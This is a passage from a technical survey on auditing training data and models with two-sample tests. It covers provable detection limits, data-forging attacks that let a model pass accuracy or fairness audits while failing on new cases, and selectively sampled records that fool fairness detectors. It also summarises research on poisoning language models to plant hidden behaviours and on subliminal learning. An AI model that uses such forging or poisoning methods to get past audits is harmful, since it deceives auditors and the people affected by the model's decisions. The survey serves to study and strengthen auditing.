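Detection also depended on how severe the change was. With 1,000 images, the method detected 96% of large changes but only 40% of small ones. It detected faint noise just 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images.

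It also flagged a difference that nobody had planted. The sixes in MNIST's official training set lean slightly further to the right than those in its official test set, although most researchers treat the two sets as random samples from one population. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. A company that trained on the official training set and was audited on the official test set could therefore fail a distribution test without having done anything wrong.

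Rabanser and colleagues suggest a way to check whether a shift is harmful. The auditor picks the rows that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new dataset, obtains their correct labels and measures the model's accuracy on them. The sixes were harmless by this check. This seems a sensible second step after any rejection, though someone has to label the rows.

The results apply to accidental shifts and random damage. The best method reduces each image to a handful of scores, and many images can produce the same scores, so a dataset can change without its scores changing. Rabanser and colleagues thought this would hardly ever happen by accident, but did not offer their method as a defence against an adversary.

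### Local changes that MMD overlooks

More recent tests target changes in a small region of the data. Ribero (2026), in the Google Research post *New framework for auditing machine unlearning*, describes a model that produces one specific output in response to an exact prompt and otherwise behaves normally. MMD is good at detecting a broad shift, such as images that are all a little brighter, but might miss a change this narrow.

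The proposed alternative uses *f-divergences*, which compare two distributions through the ratio of their densities at each point. If *p* is the density of the training data and *q* that of the reference data, an f-divergence is the average of *f*(*p*/*q*) over the reference distribution, where *f* is a convex function with *f*(1) = 0. Choosing *f*(*t*) = (*t* − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence. Suppose a rare kind of claim makes up 0.1% of the population but appears ten times as often in the training data. These claims contribute 0.001 × 9² = 0.081 to the chi-squared divergence but only 0.0045 to the total variation distance. Squaring makes a strong local excess much easier to detect, provided the auditor has enough rows to estimate the ratio there.

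Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, estimate these ratios with kernels and use permutation tests to control false alarms. One experiment comes from particle physics, where a new particle might appear as a narrow bump on a smoothly falling curve of energies. The largest bump they plot contains just under 5% of the events. With 1,000 events from each distribution, their approximation to the chi-squared divergence detected bumps up to 96% of the time and did better than ordinary MMD at every size. But MMD was the best test for smooth, wavy departures from a uniform distribution, so Ribero and colleagues also combine several tests into one, which usually performs nearly as well as the best of them.

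The post highlights the detection of a faulty privacy algorithm, SVT3, from a few thousand outputs, where previous methods had needed millions. But in the paper, with 5,000 outputs from each distribution and a significance level of 5%, the test detected the fault only 17.5% of the time, against 0% for the tester it was compared with.

A more sensitive test also flags more harmless differences. Ribero and colleagues tested whether a model had "unlearned" ten images, that is, whether it behaved like a model that had never seen them. Most of their tests rejected even models that had never seen the images, just because those models were trained for fewer steps or with a different batch size. They solved this by testing whether the model was closer to the original or to a properly retrained one. An auditor of training data could make a similar comparison only with an example of a manipulated dataset,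 and will usually not have one.

### Why small changes escape every test

The reason a small change is hard to find is clearest in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If a provider alters a share *s* of the training rows, the fraction of rows at or below any given value changes by at most *s*, and so does *D*, no matter what the new rows contain. With a threshold of 0.043, altering 2% of the rows usually won't cause a rejection, though it sometimes will, because two honest samples of this size typically start with a *D* of about 0.027. To bring the threshold down to 0.01 with 50,000 training rows, the auditor would need about 29,000 audit rows.

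One might hope that a cleverer test would avoid this problem, but there is a limit that applies to all of them. Suppose the auditor examines *n* training rows, drawn independently from a distribution in which a share *s* of rows has been replaced. With probability (1 − *s*)^*n*, the sample contains no replaced row at all. It then looks exactly like an honest sample, so the test flags it with probability α, its significance level. Even if the test flags every sample that contains a replaced row, its power is at most

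α × (1 − *s*)^*n* + 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*

and so exceeds α by at most 1 − (1 − *s*)^*n*. If one row in 10,000 is a replacement and the auditor examines 1,000 rows, this comes to 9.5 percentage points. A test at the 5% level can thus have a power of at most about 14%, even if the auditor knows the honest distribution exactly.

This matters for protocols such as HOLMES, in which the parties can save time by testing a random subset. If the auditor examines all 50,000 rows, the sample will probably contain about five replaced rows, and the bound no longer rules out detection. Detection then depends on how unusual those rows are. A simple range check would flag a claimant aged 400, but it would not flag five ordinary storm claims.

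A different bound covers replacements that resemble honest data. It says that the power exceeds α by at most

½ × √((1 + *s*²*c*)^*n* − 1)

where *c* is the chi-squared divergence between the replaced rows and the honest distribution. Suppose half of all claims in the population are storm claims, and the replacements are storm claims drawn from that same population. Then *c* is 1. If 0.1% of the rows are such replacements and the auditor examines 50,000 rows, the power exceeds the significance level by at most 11 percentage points. The same change to 10% of the rows would be easy to find, since the share of storm claims would rise from 50% to 55%.

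### How many rows a general test needs

The storm example is easy at 10% because the auditor knows which column to check. If the difference could be in any combination of columns, the auditor needs far more data.

Suppose each claim has 20 yes-or-no features. They form 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million "cells", and each claim falls into one of them. Write *k* for the number of cells and *e* for the distance between the distributions, here the sum over all cells of the difference in probability, which is twice the total variation distance. Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, proved that telling two equal distributions from two that are at least *e* apart takes a number of rows from each of order

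max(*k*^(2/3)/*e*^(4/3), *k*^(1/2)/*e*²)

For a million cells and *e* = 0.1, this gives a little over 200,000 rows, up to a constant factor. A distance of 0.1 is what results from completely replacing 5% of the rows. Even with that many rows, the test gives a correct answer only two times out of three.

Their test counts the audit rows *X* and training rows *Y* in each cell, for samples of about equal size, and adds up

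((*X* − *Y*)² − *X* − *Y*) / (*X* + *Y*)

over the cells that are not empty. If the distributions are equal, the expected total is zero, because the subtraction removes the part of the squared difference that chance produces. If they differ, the total tends to be positive.

A cell with only one row contributes zero, so all the information comes from cells with at least two rows. This is why the test needs so much data. If 1,000 claims are spread evenly over a million cells, on average fewer than one pair will share a cell. Still, 200,000 rows is far fewer than the roughly 100 million needed to estimate every cell's probability and then compare the estimates.

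Even if the auditor knows that the honest distribution is exactly uniform over the cells, the bound is still of order *k*^(1/2)/*e*², or about 100,000 training rows. Demanding a much lower error probability raises the bound fairly little. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) gives a formula that includes this probability, and reducing it from one in three to one in a thousand multiplies the *k*^(2/3) term by about 1.8 and the *k*^(1/2) term by about 2.5.

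Certifying that two distributions are *close* is even harder than rejecting the claim that they are identical. Chan and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, for a fixed *e*, the number of rows needed grows like *k*/log *k*, almost as fast as the number of cells, *k*. An equivalence test is practical for one average, as shown above, but usually not for a whole distribution with many columns.

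These bounds apply to the hardest pairs of distributions. Many real differences are much easier to find because they affect one column or follow a simple pattern, and an auditor who guesses the pattern can have a good chance of finding the difference with 1,000 rows. But designing a test to detect some patterns makes it less sensitive to others.

### Power in only a few directions

*Global Power Functions of Goodness of Fit Tests* (Janssen, 2000) makes this precise for tests that compare one sample with a known distribution. It proves that the power of any such test stays close to the significance level except for alternatives in a limited number of directions. A direction is a particular way of distorting the honest distribution, such as making older claimants more common, or making storm claims more common among new customers. Choosing a test fixes the directions in which it has good power,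 whether or not the auditor knows what they are.

A simplified argument for very small distortions shows where the limit comes from. As a distortion, measured in standard errors, grows from zero, the test's power rises from α with a slope that depends on the distortion's direction. Across directions that are uncorrelated with one another, the squares of these slopes can't add up to more than α(1 − α), which is 0.0475 at the 5% level. At that level, the best possible slope, from a one-sided test designed for a single direction, is about 0.103, and its square is about 0.0106. So of the roughly one million uncorrelated directions in a distribution over a million cells, a test can have the best slope in at most four, or half the best slope in at most 17.

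Collecting more rows doesn't change these counts. It makes every distortion larger relative to the standard error, so the auditor can detect smaller changes, but it doesn't make one test sensitive to every kind of change. This limit fits the experiments by Ribero and colleagues, in which MMD found smooth changes and the chi-squared test found narrow bumps. It also supports the earlier advice to name a few suspicious features rather than test everything. But an auditor who names them in advance should keep the list secret from a provider that might cheat.

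### A small share can have a large effect

Some changes too small to detect should still worry an auditor. The limits above apply to the share of data that has changed, but a model's behaviour can depend heavily on a few rows.

If a rare cause of damage accounts for 50 of the insurer's 50,000 training claims and all 50 have the wrong label, the model may well learn to deny every such claim. Only 0.1% of the rows have changed, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance for any column moves by at most 0.001. The accuracy audit doesn't help much either, because a sample of 1,000 claims contains only one of this kind on average and has a 37% chance of containing none. The model's overall accuracy would fall by only 0.1 percentage points, but the errors would matter a great deal to customers with this kind of damage. An auditor concerned about these customers has to collect more of their claims.

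Language models are a more extreme case. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text). They found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a hidden behaviour stayed nearly constant. The largest dataset was about 43 times the size of the smallest, so the share of documents that had to be malicious fell by roughly that factor. They saw the same pattern when they poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. An auditor who tests a fixed number of randomly chosen documents is therefore less likely to find any malicious ones as datasets grow.

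Sometimes the individual rows don't even look relevant to the behaviour they cause. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning* (summarized in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). They instructed one language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a second model on those numbers, it sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the numbers contained no reference to cats. They found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public parameters. Schrodi and colleagues later found it in another such model, Gemma-3-4B.

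*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. If that is right, the effect may be much narrower than it first seemed. The paper concentrates on models with public parameters because OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes its GPT models, so it is harder to say what happened in those.

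Subliminal learning differs from the case where a small share of rows is bad, because every row in the fine-tuning data came from the cat-loving model. With enough sequences from an ordinary model for comparison, a two-sample test might well find a difference between the two sets of numbers. But the auditor couldn't tell from the numbers whether the difference had anything to do with cats, or whether it mattered.

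### What robust two-sample tests guarantee

Real datasets contain typing errors and corrupted records, so an auditor might want a test that tolerates a few bad rows. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, designed one for data in which an adversary may have replaced up to *r* rows with anything. The auditor chooses *r* in advance and doesn't need to know which rows are bad or exactly how many there are.

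The test is a permutation test with a higher threshold. Schrab and Kim calculate that one row can change the MMD by at most √2/*n* for a kernel with values between 0 and 1, where *n* is the number of rows in the smaller dataset. They add 2*r* times this amount to the usual threshold. With 1,000 rows and *r* = 50, the addition is about 0.14, and the largest possible MMD is 1.41.

This guarantees that if the two datasets came from the same distribution before the corruption, the test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time. That protects an honest insurer with some faulty records, but it doesn't help the auditor find a small manipulation, because the test is designed to ignore anything that *r* bad rows could have caused. A test with *r* = 50 is therefore unsuitable for finding the 50 wrongly labelled claims in the earlier example.

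The second guarantee is more useful against a cheat. If the original distributions differ in MMD by more than a constant times the larger of 1/√*n* and *r*/*n*, the test will probably flag them even if someone has replaced up to *r* rows to hide the difference. No test can lower this threshold by more than a constant factor. When *r* is below roughly √*n*, about 32 rows for a sample of 1,000, the 1/√*n* term is the larger, and protecting against replaced rows raises the smallest detectable difference by at most a constant factor.

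Schrab and Kim compared two samples of 2,000 rows and 50 columns each, gradually replacing rows in one of them. The ordinary MMD test rejected as soon as there was any corruption. The robust test's false alarm rate stayed below 5% as long as no more than the chosen *r* rows were replaced, and the test eventually rejected even with *r* set to 800. Sometimes it began rejecting only when the number of replaced rows was well above *r*, because its threshold allows for worse corruption than the experiments contained. They saw similar results with film reviews.

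The auditor still has to justify a value for *r*. This is possible if the bad rows come from clerical errors or a few outside contributors, but a provider that composes its own training data can choose every row. *r* would then have to cover the whole dataset. With 1,000 rows, the addition to the threshold already equals the largest possible MMD at *r* = 500, so the test can never reject.

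## Training data composed with knowledge of the audit data

The auditor is even worse off if a provider that composes its own training data also knows the audit data. In July 2026, Luck and colleagues showed that such a provider can compose training data that makes even a standard training procedure produce a model that performs well on the audit rows and badly elsewhere. Welch's t-test and Levene's test flagged none of their forged datasets.

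The provider can learn the audit data without a leak. Luck and colleagues say that a company auditing another company's model typically discloses the data even if they are not public, and that nothing ensures the provider has finished training by then.

### Good in the audit, bad elsewhere

Luck and colleagues used six public datasets common in fairness research, each with a yes-or-no label for a model to predict, such as whether a person has a job (ACSEmployment) or will default on credit card debt (Default Credit). For each run, they set aside 30% of the rows as fresh data and 1,000 rows as audit data, or 500 for the small German Credit dataset. The remaining rows were available for training. All the rows in a dataset came from one source, so natural shift can't explain a large gap between the audit result and the result on fresh data.

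The main experiments used decision trees, and the results are averages over ten runs:

| What the provider wanted | Data | In the audit | On fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | Most extreme case reported | Over 99% accurate | Under 30% accurate |
| As many denials as possible | ACSEmployment | Nearly 100% accurate, with an ordinary denial rate | About 60% accurate, with nearly everything denied |
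| Unequal treatment of men and women | Three of the datasets | Demographic parity gap near 0 | Demographic parity gap near 1 |

A model that is right 30% of the time would score between about 27% and 33% on most samples of 1,000 independent rows, so chance does not explain the 99% audit accuracy. With two possible labels, 30% is worse than random guessing. Audit accuracy was high and real accuracy was low on all six datasets.

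The second row is closest to the insurer's case. About 60% of the people in ACSEmployment have the label that stands for "deny", so a model that denies everyone is right about 60% of the time. If these were insurance claims, roughly 400 of every 1,000 new customers would deserve approval, but hardly any would get it. The auditor would have seen a nearly perfect model with a normal denial rate.

The third row concerns fairness. The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable predictions:

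gap = |(share of men with a favourable prediction) − (share of women with a favourable prediction)|

A gap of 0 means both groups get favourable predictions equally often, and a gap of 1 means everyone in one group gets a favourable prediction and nobody in the other does. Luck and colleagues produced models that looked almost perfectly fair in the audit and were almost as unfair as possible outside it. They ran the accuracy and fairness experiments separately, so the results do not show that one model could pass both audits.

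Luck and colleagues also report that the method works when the provider knows only a small part of the audit data. In their experiments, however, the provider's knowledge and the extent of the manipulation increase together, so it is hard to tell what a partial leak does by itself. Simple arithmetic gives a limit. Suppose the auditor requires 95% accuracy and the model decides every known row correctly. If the provider knows half of the audit rows, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 95% on average:

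0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 90% = 95%

If the provider knows only a tenth of the rows, the model needs a true accuracy of about 94.4% to reach the same score. A partial leak can therefore hide a moderate shortfall in accuracy from an audit, but a model with 30% accuracy would reach that score only if about 93% of the rows had leaked.

### What the tests reported

Luck and colleagues applied Welch's test and Levene's test to one feature at a time, comparing only rows with the same label. They show detailed results for the age, education and military status features of ACSEmployment. At the 5% level, the tests should mistakenly flag about 5% of honest training sets, but they flagged 0% of the forged ones.

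The forged data resembled the honest data on these features. Among people without a job, the average age was 41.67 years in the honest training data and 41.97 in the forged data. Among people with a job, the averages were 43.92 and 43.81. The spreads were also close. The largest relative difference was in education among people with a job, where the variance was about 10% lower in the forged data. An auditor could not make this comparison, because the provider submits only one training set. However, the forged sets' test statistics were smaller than honest ones usually are, and a different kind of check might use that difference.

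Luck and colleagues built the forged datasets to pass Welch's test at the 5% level, so the 0% detection rate for that test mainly confirms that they succeeded. The result for Levene's test is more informative, because their formal guarantee covers only Welch's. They do not say how many forged datasets the 0% is based on. If it were ten, the usual 95% upper limit on the true detection rate would still be about 26%. That uncertainty matters less for Welch's test, because there is a proof that the provider can always pass it.

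### What a pass is worth

If a provider knows the audit data, passing the test slightly raises the probability that the training data was forged, whereas an auditor wants a pass to lower it.

If 100 of 1,000 providers forge their training data in this way, a test at the 5% level flags 45 of the 900 honest providers and none of the forgers. Forgers then make up 100 of the 955 providers who pass, or 10.5%, compared with 10% before the test.

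Running more tests without a correction makes this worse. Three features, two labels and two kinds of test give 12 tests. If the tests were independent, they would flag about 46% of the honest providers, and the share of forgers among those who passed would rise to 17%. A Bonferroni correction brings the false alarm rate back to about 5% but doesn't catch any forgers.

The same test can be useful when providers have trained on data from the wrong population without having seen the audit data. Suppose the 100 bad providers have done this, and the test detects it with 80% power. Then 80 of them fail and 20 pass, along with 855 honest providers, so bad providers make up 2.3% of those that pass, compared with 10% of all providers. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on what the provider knew when it chose the data. If the auditor can't rule out that the provider had the audit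 data, a pass should count as almost no evidence of honesty.

### Why Welch's test has to pass

Luck and colleagues prove that, for any audit dataset and significance level, a provider can forge training data that pass Welch's test on every feature. This is possible because of the denominator of Welch's formula, √(*v*₁/*n*₁ + *v*₂/*n*₂), where sample 1 is the audit data and sample 2 the training data. The second term can't be negative, so the denominator is at least √(*v*₁/*n*₁), the standard error of the audit mean. This minimum depends only on the audit data, so the provider can't shrink it by submitting more training rows.

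The critical value has a lower limit as well, which is 1.96 at the 5% level. It follows that the test must pass whenever

|gap between the means| ≤ 1.96 × √(*v*₁/*n*₁)

In the earlier example, with 1,000 audit rows and a standard deviation in age of 18 years, the standard error of the audit mean is 0.57 years. Any training set whose average age is within 1.1 years of the audit average will pass, whatever else it contains. An honest provider's average falls within this range about 95% of the time by chance, but a provider who knows the audit data can calculate the range and choose training data that falls within it.

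When both samples grow, the standard error shrinks towards zero, and the test eventually flags any real difference in means. Here only the auditor can narrow the window. With 10,000 audit rows, it narrows to about 0.35 years on either side, but this doesn't help if the provider knows those rows too.

A stricter significance level doesn't help either. At a level of 50%, the critical value is 0.67 and the window is 0.38 years on either side. Half of the honest providers would fail, while a provider who knows the audit average could still place the training average inside the window. The proof requires the means to be close enough to pass the test on the strictest feature, so they also pass on all the others. Correcting for multiple tests only widens the windows.

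Equivalence testing fixes another weakness of Welch's test, that a provider can pass by handing over too few records, but here it passes forged data more often than honest data. With the same 1,000 audit rows, 50,000 training rows and margin of 1.5 years, an honest dataset from exactly the same population passes about 66% of the time, because chance often puts the two means too far apart. A forged dataset with almost the same mean as the audit data always passes.

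### The measures that the theorem covers

The result for Welch's test follows from a more general theorem about summary measures, which are any numbers an auditor might calculate from each of the two datasets and compare. The theorem covers every measure that meets two conditions.

The auditor must be able to approximate the measure from a *normalised histogram*, which divides the possible rows into bins and records the share of the dataset's rows in each bin. One bin might contain storm claims from customers aged 40 to 44 labelled "approve". Because the histogram records shares rather than counts, a dataset of 1,000 rows and one of 50,000 can have the same normalised histogram.

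The other condition is that one added row must barely change the measure. For a dataset *D* with |*D*| rows, the approximation may change by at most *c*/|*D*|, where *c* is a fixed number. If *γ* is the largest possible error of the approximation, the theorem says that, for any *ε* greater than 2*γ*, a provider can compose forged training data for which

|measure on the audit data − measure on the training data| ≤ *ε*

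The average age meets both conditions if all ages are between 0 and 100. With bins one year wide, the histogram gives the average to within a year, and narrower bins give it more precisely. Adding one person changes the average of 1,000 ages by at most 0.1 years, and the average of 50,000 ages by at most 0.002 years. Luck and colleagues prove that the mean of any bounded feature meets both conditions. They also say that a histogram can approximate the standard deviation.

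The bins can combine several features with the label, so a histogram also captures averages within subgroups. Training data that matches the audit data's histogram can therefore pass the label-conditional tests described earlier. Those tests exposed a training set in which someone had reversed the rule for storm claims, but whoever made that set had not tried to match the audit data within each label.

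The definition also seems to include some of the stronger tests, though Luck and colleagues do not discuss them. For ages in whole years, a histogram with one bin per year contains everything the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses, and one added row changes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance by at most 1/|*D*|. The Wasserstein distance on a bounded column also appears to qualify. So does maximum mean discrepancy with a smooth kernel chosen in advance, since one added row changes it by at most about √2/|*D*|. If this is right, these tests' greater sensitivity to honest differences gives the auditor no extra protection here. It is harder to tell whether classifier tests qualify, because their results depend on what a newly trained classifier happens to learn.

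Such summary measures fail because they weight each row by its share of the data, while a model's decisions can depend on very few rows. The 50 wrongly labelled claims among 50,000 affected decisions on only one rare type of claim, but a provider who knows the audit data can use the difference between a row's weight and its influence to make a model fail on most claims outside the audit.

Luck and colleagues argue that their conditions are reasonable for an audit measure. A little noise in the data could drastically change a measure that can't be approximated from a histogram, they say, and no single row should decide whether a provider passes. These are good reasons when the auditor wants to be fair to an honest provider with a few odd records, but they are less convincing when the auditor is looking for a cheat, because a check designed to find individual suspicious rows should react strongly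 to one row. The largest value in a column, for example, doesn't meet the second condition, and neither do measures that depend on the number of rows of some kind instead of their share.

### Error rates without independence

The theorem shows that the provider can pass the test. The effect on the test's stated error rates also matters, because every test in the previous two sections relies on the same assumption about how the data were collected.

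A significance level of 5% means that the test would flag an honest provider in about 5% of repeated audits. If the auditor draws 1,000 new rows for each audit, their average age varies around the population average with a standard deviation of 0.57 years. An honest provider's training average doesn't follow these changes, so the gap between the two averages also varies and is sometimes large enough for a flag. The 5% rate depends on the two samples varying independently.

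A provider that sees each audit sample before composing the training data can keep the gap close to zero in every audit, so that the test never flags anything. The test's false alarm rate is then no longer 5%, and its power to detect a difference of 1.6 years is no longer 80%, because both now depend on what the provider does.

Permutation tests have the same problem, even though they assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. Their limit on false alarms holds only if the real split is equivalent to a random one, and it isn't when the provider has chosen one set knowing the other. The power of these tests is also unknown, and requiring more rows doesn't restore it.

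An auditor can try to restore independence by comparing the training data with a second reference sample that the provider has never seen. This improves the comparison, but only a little if the auditor looks only at averages. The audit data are a genuine sample of the population, so training data that match their averages will also have averages close to those of the population. Suppose the training average equals the average of the 1,000 audit rows the provider knows, and the auditor compares it with the average of 1,000 secret rows. Welch's test would then flag the forged data about 16% of the time, compared with 5% for genuine data.

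The auditor would do much better to run the *model* on the secret rows. A model that is right only 30% of the time would get about 700 of the 1,000 rows wrong, which the auditor would notice without a statistical test. The auditor wants to know how the model behaves on new claims, and the similarity of the datasets is only indirect evidence of that.

### How far the result extends

Luck and colleagues prove that a decision tree can decide every audit row correctly and still deny every claim that isn't very close to an audit row. The proof applies to trees that keep splitting until all the training rows in each final group have the same label.

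An auditor may not be able to prevent this by requiring smaller trees. Luck and colleagues tested XGBoost, a popular algorithm that combines many trees, using 500 trees with at most ten levels each. The proof does not apply to these models, but a modified version of the method still produced models that passed accuracy audits on all three datasets, with results averaged over five runs.

The results for neural networks are weaker. On ACSEmployment, the networks averaged 88.82% accuracy on the audit data and 69.83% on held-out data over ten runs. A gap of 19 percentage points would matter a lot to customers, but these networks would fail an audit that required 95% accuracy. Luck and colleagues also tried a network with 226 million parameters on an artificial dataset with eight features. They call the evidence preliminary and leave open how a network's capacity affects the result. Their published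 test results are for the data used to train decision trees, so it is unclear whether the networks' training data would pass the same tests.

They prove that measures of a certain kind can't detect the manipulation, but not that detection is impossible. They think other statistical tests are unlikely to work either, but they have not proved this and leave it to future work. Their belief is plausible for tests that compare overall distributions, for the reasons above. It seems less well supported for checks of individual rows or of the relationship between the two datasets, which their experiments did not include.

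An earlier version of the work, *Data Forging Attacks on Cryptographic Model Certification*, was listed by the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025 and reported the same contrast between 99% and 30% accuracy. The 2026 preprint by Luck and colleagues is listed as a major revision of a paper published at USENIX Security 2026, a peer-reviewed conference, so some details may differ from the reviewed text. The code is public, but nobody seems to have published an independent replication as of October 2026. The criticism of "data forging attacks" by Suliman and colleagues concerns forged training logs and is not a reply to this work.

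Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026) note in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* that a provider can overfit to an evaluation dataset just by knowing it, even if the dataset represents the population perfectly. Their methods, which let an auditor check a provider's claims about a model with fewer evaluations, therefore assume that the auditor collects the data after training and that the provider does not change the model afterwards. Their point about overfitting supports the explanation for the gap between audit and real performance, but they did not test whether two-sample tests can detect forged training data.

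## Audit samples supplied by the company under audit

In some audits, the provider picks the examples on which the auditor judges its model, so a dishonest provider doesn't have to find out the audit data in advance, as it does when the auditor chooses them. An insurer that has made 20,000 decisions might send the auditor 2,000 of them and call them a random selection. If it selected them to look good, the auditor can do every calculation correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion about the other 18,000.

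The null hypothesis is now that the sample is a random draw from the full data. The auditor can't test this with the sample alone, so the test depends heavily on what else the auditor can compare it with.

### The disparate impact ratio

Most of the work on selected samples concerns fairness audits, and many of these use the *disparate impact ratio*. It divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the other's, with the lower rate on top:

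disparate impact ratio = (lower favourable rate) / (higher favourable rate)

A ratio of 1 means both groups get favourable decisions equally often. If the insurer approves 60% of men's claims and 30% of women's, the ratio is 0.5 and the demographic parity gap is 0.3. If it approves 2% and 1%, the ratio is still 0.5, but the gap is only 0.01.

Regulators often require a ratio of at least 0.8. Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, trace its use in the United States to official guidelines on employee selection and to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The court held that a hiring process can be illegal because of its unequal results, even if the employer doesn't use the protected attribute to decide.

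A regulator may see only a subset of the decisions because the full file contains personal data and business secrets, or because other rules restrict who may hold it. The company then chooses which decisions to disclose.

The ratio depends on only two columns, the person's group and the model's decision. To raise it, the company must supply a sample with too large a share of approved women, too small a share of approved men, or both. The ages and claim sizes in the sample can look natural, but the combination of group and decision can't match the full data. So anyone who knows the true approval rates can detect the selection if the sample is large enough. Auditors in the early studies had less information than this.

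### Detectors without the full picture

*Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) considers a company that publishes some of its records, with its decisions, as evidence that it is fair. A *detector* is anyone who tries to find out whether the company chose those records to mislead.

They measure the detector's success with a game from cryptography. Someone flips a fair coin. On heads, the company reveals a selected sample, and on tails, a random one. The detector examines the sample and guesses how the coin fell. The detector's *advantage* is

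advantage = |(probability of a correct guess) − 1/2|

A detector's advantage is its average accuracy on random and selected samples minus 1/2. It ranges from 0, for a detector that does no better than guessing, to 1/2, for one that is always right. A test with a 5% significance level and 80% power correctly classifies 95% of random samples and 80% of selected ones. Its average accuracy is 87.5%, so its advantage is 0.375. A test that flags 5% of each kind of sample has an advantage of 0.

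Fukuchi and colleagues then prove an upper limit on the advantage of a detector who knows the honest distribution exactly and runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative curves. For a sample of *K* records, and unless the test's threshold is very low,

advantage ≤ (*K*/*C*)^(1/*s*) × *W* + 4 × *K*! × ((1 + *T*)/*K*)^*K*

*W* is the Wasserstein distance between the distributions that random and selected samples come from. *C* and *s* are constants that describe how tightly the honest values cluster. *T* is the total variation distance between the honest and selected shares of each combination of group and decision. The second term vanishes quickly and is already below one in a million for 20 records and a *T* of 0.1, so the limit depends almost entirely on *W*. A company that keeps *W* small enough leaves this detector with almost no advantage.

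*T* measures the change that makes the sample look fair, but it appears only in the term that vanishes, because the test examines a feature such as income, not the combination of group and decision. Fukuchi and colleagues conclude that any realistic detector would do even worse than their ideal one, since it has less information. That seems right for a detector that runs the same test on the same column, but a detector with access to the true decision rates could use a much better test.

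Fukuchi and colleagues simulated a loan company that approved one group 20 percentage points more often than the other and published 200 of its 1,000 records. The detector had 200 independent reference records showing each person's income and group, but not the company's decisions. They tested income overall and within each group, and repeated the experiment 100 times. In the settings that suited the company best, all three tests flagged the selected samples about 5% of the time, the same as the significance level. Samples selected by a cruder method were easier to detect.

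The detector could have performed far better with the decisions. In a random sample of 100 people from each group, the approval rates would differ by about 20 points, with a standard error of 7. A published difference of zero would be almost three standard errors below that.

Fukuchi and colleagues also used real records of criminal defendants in Florida and of incomes in the United States. For these data, they compared Wasserstein distances instead of running formal tests, because they had found the tests too weak when applied to many columns at once. For the defendants, the least conspicuous selections of 2,000 records were no further from the reference data than random selections.

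### Testing the model's outputs

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) considers an auditor who knows more. The company has already handed over its model's output and the group for every person in its data, so the auditor knows that the two groups get different results. The company replies that the difference has a legitimate cause. For example, if a job involves carrying heavy objects, a model that selects for strength will favour men even if it ignores sex.

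To check this, the auditor uses SHAP, a method that divides the difference in outputs among the model's features. A large share for sex would suggest that the model uses it directly. The calculation requires people's complete records, and the company agrees to supply them for only a small sample of each group.

The auditor checks each group's sample with two tests. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the outputs for the supplied people with the outputs for equally many people whom the auditor picked at random. A *Wald test* compares the average output in the sample with the known average for the whole group. Its statistic for a sample of *M* people is

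*z* = (sample average − group average) / (standard deviation in the group / √*M*)

The detector applies two tests to each of two groups, so a Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by four, giving 1.25% for each comparison. When Laberge and colleagues ran the detector on random samples, it raised false alarms between 3.8% and 5.0% of the time.

They then tried 46 selections, with samples of 200 people. The selections typically cut the apparent importance of the sensitive feature by about 90% on two of the four datasets and by about half on the other two. The detector consistently missed them, partly because the simulated company knew the detector and used only selection methods that the detector flagged less than 10% of the time.

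The auditor also made the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test less powerful than it could have been, by comparing the supplied sample with a fresh random sample of 200 despite having the outputs for everyone. With 200 people in each sample, a test at the 1.25% significance level rejects if the largest gap between the two cumulative distribution curves exceeds about 0.16. Comparing the supplied sample with the outputs of a large group would lower this threshold to about 0.11.

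A more sensitive test of the outputs might still not be enough, because SHAP's result also depends on people's other features, and the auditor has no reference data for those. The company can supply people with typical outputs but unusual features. Knowing every output helps a great deal for checking a difference in outputs, but much less for finding where that difference comes from.

### A supervisory authority with the full data

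Lafargue and colleagues add a third party that has both the features and the decisions. The *auditee* (the model provider) holds all the data and submits a subset. The *auditor* calculates the disparate impact ratio from that subset alone. A *supervisory authority*, such as a banking regulator or a court-appointed expert, can demand the full dataset and check whether the subset represents it.

The authority can also calculate the ratio on the full data, so it doesn't need a two-sample test to learn that the model is unfair. The test helps it decide whether the company submitted a misleading sample, which is a separate offence in this set-up. An honest company's sample may look fairer than the full data by chance.

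Most of its tests resemble the permutation tests described earlier, except that the authority can draw random samples from the full data. If the submitted sample is further from the full data than 95% of random samples of the same size, the authority rejects the claim that the sample is random.

Lafargue and colleagues ran seven tests. One was a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the predictions within each group. The other six used Wasserstein distance, maximum mean discrepancy and the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. They applied each of these three measures to group and prediction alone, and also to all the columns together.

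They used seven datasets, and measured how high the ratio could go before the tests caught the selection. For each setting they generated 100 samples and kept the highest ratio among those that passed all seven tests:

| Dataset | Ratio in the full data | Highest undetected ratio, 10% sample | Highest undetected ratio, 20% sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
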